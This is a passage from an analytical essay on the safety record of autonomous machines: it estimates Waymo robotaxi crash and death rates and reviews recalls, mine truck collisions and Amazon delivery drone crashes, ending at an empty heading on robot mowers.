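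In the example with a thousand kinds, the fleet has about 2,700 rare encounters in 271 million miles, and about 180 kinds appear exactly once. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of rare encounters gives 6.6%, which matches the 66 kinds in 1,000 that are still unseen. The heavy-tailed car would have about 271 rare encounters over the same distance, nearly all of kinds seen only once, so its estimate would be close to 100%. A developer who keeps a good log could therefore tell which of the two cars a real one resembles without knowing how many kinds exist.

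Published crash reports allow a rough estimate of the chance that the next serious crash will be of a new kind. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the online newsletter Understanding AI, sorts 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Most fall into groups, such as the 24 in which another vehicle ran into the back of a taxi waiting at a stop sign or light. About eight are the only crash of their kind, including one in which a taxi stopped on a teenager's foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. The article does not specifically describe another seven. The chance of a new kind of crash was between about 10% and 20%, depending on how many of those seven were also unique.

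This estimate covers only serious crashes, most of which other drivers caused, not everything unusual that the taxis met. Sorting the crashes into finer categories would raise it. Clusters of related events also distort it, because fifty taxis meeting one flood would count as fifty repeats. The estimate depends on a complete log, since a surprise that the machine handled without anyone noticing would not be counted. Even a reliable estimate gives only the probability of something new, not how much harm it would do.

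### Deaths in 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the RAND distance. The company says this is still too little for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths in those areas, so it reports deaths only as part of wider categories such as "serious injury or worse". Human drivers would have had nearly 60 crashes in that category over the same distance.

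Estimating how many deaths human drivers would have caused requires a more recent rate than RAND's. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* cites a recent annual toll of more than 39,000 deaths on US roads, and Waymo says Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. These figures give a rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.3 expected deaths in 271.3 million miles.

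Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026 and reported that the taxis were not considered at fault in any of them. In the earliest, in San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV ran at high speed into cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person (Understanding AI, *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car (Understanding AI, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

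The Dallas death happened after the end of June, in a city outside the mileage total, which leaves two deaths in 271.3 million miles. At the human death rate, the expected number is 3.3, but a fleet with exactly that rate would still have two or fewer about 36% of the time. The 95% range for the fleet's true rate is 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, or from less than a tenth of the national rate to more than twice that rate.

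The comparison is also rough because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo tally includes every fatal crash in which one of its taxis was hit. Waymo warns against this mismatch and says the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If fatal crashes also averaged 1.8 vehicles, a human-driven fleet of the same size would have been involved in nearly six of them, and the chance of two or fewer would fall to about one in fifteen. That is more encouraging, but still short of the usual standard of proof.

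Crash rates also depend on where the driving takes place. The national figure includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Rates vary widely even between cities. According to Waymo, human drivers have 0.39 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in its San Francisco area and 0.10 in Phoenix. The company therefore advises against using a national average.

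If we count only deaths that the taxi caused, the national rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles is not a fair benchmark, because it includes deaths in crashes that the other party caused. According to the available accounts, the taxi has caused no deaths, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national rate. But if human drivers were at fault in half of the fatal crashes they were involved in, the fair benchmark would be about half the national rate, and the taxi would not have driven enough miles to show that it meets it.

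More driving will narrow the range. If the Dallas death is counted, Waymo would need to reach about 640 million miles without a fourth death before its 95% upper limit fell below the national rate. At its early 2026 pace, it could get there in about two years.

### New software and new cities

The machine and its surroundings change while the miles accumulate, but all these calculations assume that they stay the same. Waymo's fleet drove at least a third of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026, and it has run many versions of the software over the years.

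*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats this as a problem for insurers. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims are a good guide to next year's, but each software release suddenly changes what the insurer is covering. Waymo pools all its releases, arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power and that safety researchers commonly combine different versions of a technology. It assesses each new release separately, with other methods, before putting it on the road. Because the pooled figure averages over past versions, the current version could be better or worse.

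A developer that discarded its old evidence at every software release would have very little left. With monthly releases and a fleet driving 15 million miles a month, a month without a death would give an upper limit of 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about sixteen times the national rate. But counting all the old evidence could understate the risk. Suppose an update has a 99% chance of leaving the death rate unchanged and a 1% chance of introducing a defect that multiplies it by 100. The expected rate then roughly doubles, although the update is almost certainly harmless. How much the old evidence should count depends on how confidently the developer can rule out such a defect, and the old miles cannot show whether the update introduced one.

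For a move to a new city, insurers have a method of keeping part of the evidence. Credibility theory estimates a group's risk by blending its own record with the average of all groups. The weight on the group's own record is

Z = w / (w + K)

where w is the group's exposure and K is the random variation within groups divided by the true variation between them. A city with a long record gets a high weight. So does any city if cities really differ a lot, because the average is then a poor guide.

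Jang applied an extended version of this to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, over 116 million miles. The estimate for each city put a weight of 0.12 to 0.46 on that city's own record and the rest on the pooled evidence. Blending the two worked much better than treating the cities separately, so evidence about crash frequency seems to carry over between cities to some extent. But these crashes happened about once every 180,000 miles, hundreds of times more often than deaths.

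The predictions for new cities also rest partly on assumption. With a standard, loose prior on how much cities differ, Jang's model gave ranges for a new city that spanned several orders of magnitude. He narrowed them by assuming that cities differ less. He also tried using maps and human crash records to identify similar cities, but calculated that the benefit would be detectable only once the taxis had operated in about twelve cities.

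When a fleet moves to a new city, its old record is likely to provide the least evidence about conditions that were rare in the old cities. Suppose one mile in a thousand in the old cities has heavy rain. A fleet with 271 million miles has driven only 271,000 in heavy rain, and even if nobody died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate in heavy rain is about 1,100 per 100 million miles. If one mile in fifty in the new city has heavy rain, the old record could not rule out 22 deaths in heavy rain per 100 million miles driven in all weather. The record provides even less evidence about snow, because Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall.

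New situations can arise at the edge of the operating domain. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not yet cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles went around it safely, but a fifth collided with a pickup while trying to pass. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

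## What do the records of driverless taxis show?

Waymo's comparison of its taxis with human drivers covers only surface streets and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, so it presumably excludes the pickup that fell from US 101. It is still the largest public record of driverless machines operating around strangers, and a good way to test the claim that rare situations make up most of the remaining risk.

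### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three crashes rather than 58. Based on the rates for each city, two of the three were in the San Francisco area and one was in Phoenix, so two of them are probably the fatal collisions in San Francisco and Tempe, in which other people ran into a taxi. The reduction in crashes with injuries of any severity is 82%, or about 183 crashes rather than 1,024.

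Three serious crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely. A fleet with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires from every company running driverless vehicles. These reports cover any contact that causes damage or injury. To decide whether a crash was serious, Waymo requests the police report and checks for an incapacitating injury or a death. If the police report doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the crash as unknown, so the count of three serious crashes may rise.

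The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage figures for the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, and gives more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records because nobody reports them, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmark for serious injuries, so the 95% reduction may be slightly too low.

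Waymo chose the method and did the calculations, so outside checks are important. It publishes the list of crashes and the mileage, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hours its taxis operate because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

The benchmark also includes old cars, which lack some newer safety features. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million miles. The taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap.

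Reports of a growing number of crashes are consistent with these records. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

### The crashes that remain

Waymo sorts the injury crashes by type and estimates how many of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance.

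| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
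| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

These groups add up to 167 crashes, which leaves about 16 of the 183 unclassified. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of the taxis' injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. The taxis have about half as many of these collisions as the benchmark, but the reductions in other types are much larger. Hardly any taxis leave the road or hit a fixed object in a single-vehicle crash, and very few collide with crossing traffic.

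Most of the crashes that remain in this record are rear-end collisions, which are among the most common accidents on any road. According to the argument for rare situations, once developers fix the common failures, the remaining ones should be unusual. But a machine has less control over a distracted driver behind it than over whether it runs a red light.

The airbag figures fit this explanation. About 80 crashes set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, but only about 13 set one off in the taxi. The benchmark rates imply that when a human is driving, an airbag in that driver's own car deploys in about two-thirds of such crashes. A car that runs into the back of a taxi may well set off its own front airbags but not the taxi's.

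Crash types are coarse, though, and can hide an unusual cause. A taxi that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag and one that waits at a red light can both be hit from behind and counted in the front-to-rear row. Understanding AI's count of serious crashes is somewhat reassuring, because 24 of the taxis hit from behind were waiting at a stop sign or light.

### Outside analyses of crash types

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, compares the mix of crash types. This doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that publish none, though nearly four-fifths of its driverless crashes are still Waymo's. Jang reduced 3,773 company filings to 2,450 separate crashes and used a language model to sort the written accounts into the crash types that federal statisticians use. He then compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported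 crashes. Companies must report far more minor collisions than human drivers must, so he tried several definitions of a reportable crash and claimed a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

The records show two differences between the crashes of driverless taxis and those of human drivers. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of the taxis' crashes, between 23% and 46% of the share among human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was between 19% and 56%. The single-vehicle result is firmer, because Jang could check the model's labels against other fields in the filings and found that its errors made the difference look smaller than it was. He could not check the labels for turning crashes directly.

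In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. Part of this difference could arise because driverless vehicles brake hard and are hit from behind more often as a result. Jang checked for this by comparing how often the struck vehicle was stationary, and found that struck driverless vehicles were stationary less often than struck human-driven ones (52% against 65%). He concludes that the data don't show such an effect. But a car that is still braking when it is hit isn't stationary either, so this check doesn't rule out hard braking as a cause.

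The written accounts need careful reading because the operators write them. Recorded contact points showed that the driverless vehicle was the one that struck in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model identified only 7 of these from the accounts, so he used the contact points for his ratio. Anyone who sorts crashes by reading the accounts, as Understanding AI did, may also miss crashes of this kind.

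Jang also found that 52% of the driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the vehicle, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among the crashes he compared for severity, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one. He estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the 82%.

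Other outside studies agree on the direction of the result, though not on its size. Jang cites a study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. It found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Jang also cites Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched crashes by their circumstances and found automated vehicles less likely to crash in most circumstances but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. This is evidence of a weakness in a common condition, though their data include cars in which a person was driving with assistance.

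### Two earlier investigations

Investigators can trace the chain of causes behind a crash, which the crash type does not record. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reported on the case in 2019.

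The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside crossings. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not respond for another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

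On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company General Motors owned, was involved in an unusual collision in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which braked hard but ran over her. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet as it did so.

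California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. A law firm that Cruise hired found that its staff had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024. The initial situation was rare, but a man was thrown against a Waymo in much the same way in Dallas less than three years later. The dragging also depended on an ordinary-looking rule that was not designed for a person under the car.

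### Floodwater

The fault behind the San Antonio flood case affected the whole fleet. According to NHTSA's recall filing, taxis on higher-speed roads might slow but not stop for a lane that their software had classified as potentially impassable. Driving slowly through a puddle is sensible, but the software evidently lacked a good enough rule for when not to cross.

Waymo narrowed the taxis' operating domain on the day of the flood and filed the recall on 6 May. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo told TTNews that it was working on software safeguards and refining its operations in intense rain.

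The restrictions don't seem to have been enough. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall covered only higher-speed roads, so some of these cases may have happened on other streets.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its taxis drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the taxis did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures.

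On 18 May, seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other freeway hazard. In the second case, the software can detect the cones and still rate driving between them as safer. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his taxi sped up in a construction zone that month, with warning signs around it and police in the distance.

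Waymo took its taxis off freeways again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before it updated the last vehicle.

The fix did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and on 9 November three taxis drove into an active construction zone, as Rivers reported from the new recall documents. A day later, on another freeway, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. It used the shoulder until police blocked that too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock after moving to California confused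 him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A machine in an unfamiliar situation should do roughly the same.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from all the state's freeways, calling the taxis "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The department will lift the restriction only when Waymo provides evidence that the taxis can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

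Of the 24 entries into closed lanes in Waymo's filings, 15 happened on three days. Every taxi in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next is likely to misread it too.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed a second recall of its whole fleet on 19 November because of a crash on 8 May 2026. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a taxi stopped when one signaled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the taxi. The intersection looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the most detailed account available.

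The taxi apparently detected the officer and recognized the signal, but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted the car to wait. The taxi's belief about the intersection should have kept the instruction until something cancelled it. Waymo rolled out an update between mid-September and 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

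### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo driving around such a bus. The Austin school district eventually documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles.

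Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its taxis already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After that, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that it was blocking the bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature and the prediction method each had a sensible purpose, but their interaction caused the defect, which is a clear case of what Koopman, Kane and Black call fault reinjection.

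Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph and then illegally passed a school bus. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service.

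On 12 January 2026 another taxi passed a school bus in Austin, this time because of a remote assistant's error. The taxi stopped correctly and sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that six vehicles, including the taxi, passed the bus during that stop. Human drivers were presumably at the wheel of the other five, so people make this mistake too. But remote assistants are supposed to help when the software is uncertain, and here the taxi would have done better without that help.

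NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every vehicle had the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true, because the first correction may have fixed one cause and left others that later changes reduced.

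This case probably doesn't belong with the rare situations. Stopped school buses are uncommon per mile driven, but a city like Austin has them every school day, and every developer knows about them.

### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and its traffic lights went dark. Waymo taxis stalled at the dark lights and blocked streets, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the aggregator Head Topics. Waymo shut down the service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand.

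Waymo said soon afterwards that its taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote assistant a request for confirmation. It said that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the blackout had caused a backlog of requests. Taxis that could handle one dark signal with a few seconds of help therefore got stuck when hundreds failed at once.

### Withdrawing a machine from difficult conditions

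Waymo's first response to most of these failures was to keep its taxis away from the conditions in which they had failed. Keeping taxis off freeways, for example, is a quick way to prevent them from entering closed freeway lanes, and it doesn't require knowing why the software failed.

This works only for conditions that the operator can predict. Waymo can mark planned roadworks on its maps because a highway agency announces them, but rolling roadblocks are not announced in advance, and water on a road can rise faster than a weather service updates its warnings. When the operator can't predict a hazard, it has to exclude a much larger area than the hazard occupies, such as every fast road in a district during heavy rain, or every freeway in the country. The taxi must also stay within the boundary, which one failed to do when it strayed onto US 101 in October 2025.

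While a fleet stays off freeways, it also collects no driverless experience on them, so its operator cannot show that a new fix works. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. These tests should reveal whether the software still enters closed lanes, but not what the taxi would do next, because a careful specialist will take over first.

Keeping the taxis off freeways also carries risk, because passengers who would have taken the freeway now travel on surface streets, where the taxis have an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles. Waymo publishes no comparison for freeways, so outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction reduces the number of people hurt. The case for California's order rests on how badly a road crew could be hurt, and on Waymo having already had one chance to fix the problem.

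### Where rare situations dominate, and where they do not

Most of the recalls and restrictions involve unusual conditions. The five recalls filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concerned school buses, floodwater, construction zones, closed lanes and police signals. This is partly because a recall has to identify a defect, and being hit from behind while waiting at a red light is not one, however often it happens.

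Long-tail events do not account for most of the injuries counted so far. The filings contain no reports of injuries from the closed-lane entries, the San Antonio flood or the school-bus violations. Even some of the crashes that draw an investigation involve familiar hazards. A child running out from between parked cars, for example, is one of the first hazards that learner drivers hear about. According to NHTSA, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off on 23 January 2026, and the child suffered minor injuries.

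The potential for severe harm is harder to judge, but the closed-lane entries allow a rough calculation. The taxis have had about three serious crashes on surface streets. If each of the 24 entries into closed lanes had more than a one-in-eight chance of ending in a serious crash, they would be expected to add more than three. None of the entries ended in one. If the entries were independent trials, that record would put the 95% upper limit on the chance at about 12%, close to one in eight. But taxis that follow one another into the same closure are hardly independent. Counting each of the three clustered days as a single trial leaves 12 trials and raises the limit to about 22%, or about five serious crashes from 24 entries.

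So the records do not yet rule out that closed lanes alone carry as much risk of serious harm as all ordinary driving. The true risk may well be far lower, since the taxis could still detect and avoid workers after entering a closed lane. Waymo could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how close each taxi came to a person and how fast it was moving.

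## What do the records of other outdoor machines show?

Waymo's published mileage lets outsiders calculate a crash rate for its taxis. For most other outdoor machines, the public has only scattered incident reports. A report can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and that it has happened before, but it can't give a failure rate because it doesn't record the hours without incident. A collection of reports also can't show what share of failures comes from rare situations, because regulators and journalists write about events that carry a lesson or make news. The reports mostly describe hazards that anyone planning the work could have named, such as rain, a crane or an overhead cable.

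### Mine trucks

On the night of 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia. An unloaded truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to the state regulator's account in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Mining Technology puts their speeds at 14 and 27 km/h and reports that no workers were present, so nobody was hurt. The only guidance on heavy rain in the state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining was a general statement about suspending work in bad weather.

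Heavy rain is unusual in that part of Australia, but foreseeable. The regulator put much of the responsibility on people. It told Fully Loaded that operators in control rooms, some at the mine and some in Perth (roughly 1,000 km from Jimblebar), control these systems, and that verifying local conditions is critical.

Keeping people off the haul road did not stop the trucks from sliding, but it limited the harm to damaged trucks. In the risk sum, it reduced the harm without changing the frequency of rain or the chance of failure.

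That protection no longer applies when someone has to approach a truck. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that stopped, as the protocol required, after a communications trailer failed and wireless coverage shrank. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually, and both trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to board. Stopping was a sensible response to the lost signal, but it also led to people being sent within reach of the trucks.

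Mines also mix driverless trucks with vehicles that people drive. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator on a night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck's assigned path, and the two vehicles collided. A signpost could have prevented the collision, whereas a better object detector might only have made it less severe.

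Fortescue, another iron ore company, said in early 2019 that its driverless trucks had covered more than 24.7 million km since 2012. If they injured nobody over that distance, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their injury rate at about 12 per 100 million km, a quarter of the US road injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used. But haul roads have hardly any people on them, so a more useful measure of exposure would be how often a person comes within reach of a moving truck. Mining companies don't appear to publish that.

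Research on these incidents also started late. In *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, Pascoe (2020) compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of mineworkers. Pascoe claims the thesis is the first evaluation of its kind, although Fortescue's trucks had been running for about eight years by then.

### Delivery drones

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), a copy of the NTSB's accounts, gives the timings. The ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 06:58 and found no obstacles. A construction crew raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone hit it at 09:49. The next scan was due around midday.

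The planned altitude was about 200 feet, within a few feet of the crane operator's estimate of the crane's height. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of the investigators' records, lists daylight, calm wind and ten miles of visibility, so the weather does not explain the accident.

The crane operator had stopped work and was assessing the first strike when the second drone arrived. It had left the delivery centre at 09:56, about seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. A rule that paused all launches whenever a drone stopped sending data would probably have saved the second drone, without requiring any knowledge of cranes.

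Amazon resumed deliveries two days later. In *Amazon resumes drone delivery after two of its aircraft crashed into crane* (Skores, 2025), a spokesperson said the company was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, but had added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. Amazon also advertises an on-board system for detecting and avoiding obstacles. Either that system failed to detect a crane it was supposed to detect, or it wasn't designed to detect cranes and the safety of the route depended on two rooftop scans a day. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's argument that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes indicated a systemic problem.

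Two more drones of the same model, the MK30, had crashed on 16 December 2024 at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. They cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet, four minutes apart, because their software registered a landing after faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents, says the drones were flying in light rain and that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

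Accounts disagree about whether rain contributed to the crashes. According to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found that no rain fell in the area that day. The probable cause given in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, with no mention of rain. All the accounts cite the update as a cause. If the day was dry, the crashes did not require unusual conditions and, like the school-bus violations, resulted from defects introduced by new software.

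The previous model, the MK27, might have survived the fault. It had two metal switches that closed when the drone touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors agreed. If each sensor independently gave a false landing signal on one flight in 10,000, two of the three would do so together on about one flight in 33 million. This arrangement protects against any cause of a bad lidar reading, even one nobody has thought of, as long as it doesn't also close a switch. Amazon called Bloomberg's account misleading. It said that it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several inputs to prevent a bad lidar reading from causing an accident. Amazon had also discovered, after flying near Phoenix, that desert dust could disturb the altitude readings.

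Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have hit cables over customers' gardens at least twice, a year apart, so the extra year of experience evidently did not solve the problem of thin cables. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery, and then landed safely. On 20 November 2026, another hit a thin fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and damaged the neighbour's garage. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* reports, from the aviation regulator's preliminary account, that the drone also became entangled in power lines.

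Public figures allow a rough estimate of how often Amazon's delivery drones crash. Amazon told WXYZ that it delivers nearly 6,000 packages a day by drone and had delivered hundreds of thousands in 2026 (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). The press reported at least two crashes during deliveries that year, one in Huntington Woods and one in February, when a drone flew into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, according to FLYING. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000, two crashes amount to one per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries, or one every 17 to 75 days at 6,000 deliveries a day.

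The true rate could be higher, because the count of crashes is incomplete. The Federal Aviation Administration told WXYZ that operators must report incidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 of property damage, excluding damage to the drone, so a crash that destroys only the drone may not appear in the figures. Two crashes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Crashes at a test range shouldn't count towards this rate, because testers create hazards on purpose. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test at Pendleton in which Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone overhead to see how the MK30 would make an emergency landing. The test ended in a collision. It helps show how the drone handles a rare combination of obstacles, but not how often such combinations occur in customers' gardens.

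### Delivery robots and tractors

Hardly any public records give incident rates by distance or operating hours for pavement delivery robots or autonomous tractors. For both, an average over ordinary encounters would probably hide the cases that matter most.

A bump from a slow robot may only bruise a pedestrian on foot, but it could tip over someone in a wheelchair, who also can't step off the kerb to get out of the way. Because most pedestrians don't use mobility aids, a robot could have a low rate of injury per mile and still be dangerous to those who do. When a small robot can't determine what to do, it can usually stop safely, but not on the rails at a railway crossing.

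A tractor camera that reliably detects a person standing in stubble may miss a child or a deer lying in tall maize. Suppose a tractor encounters an animal in its path once every 200 hours of work. If it detects 99% of them, as it might on open ground, it will hit one about every 20,000 hours. If it detects only half of them in the crop, it will hit one every 400 hours. Estimating how often a tractor will hit an animal or a person therefore requires a detection rate measured in the crop, as well as a count of how often animals and people are in it.

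### Robot mowers and hedgehogs

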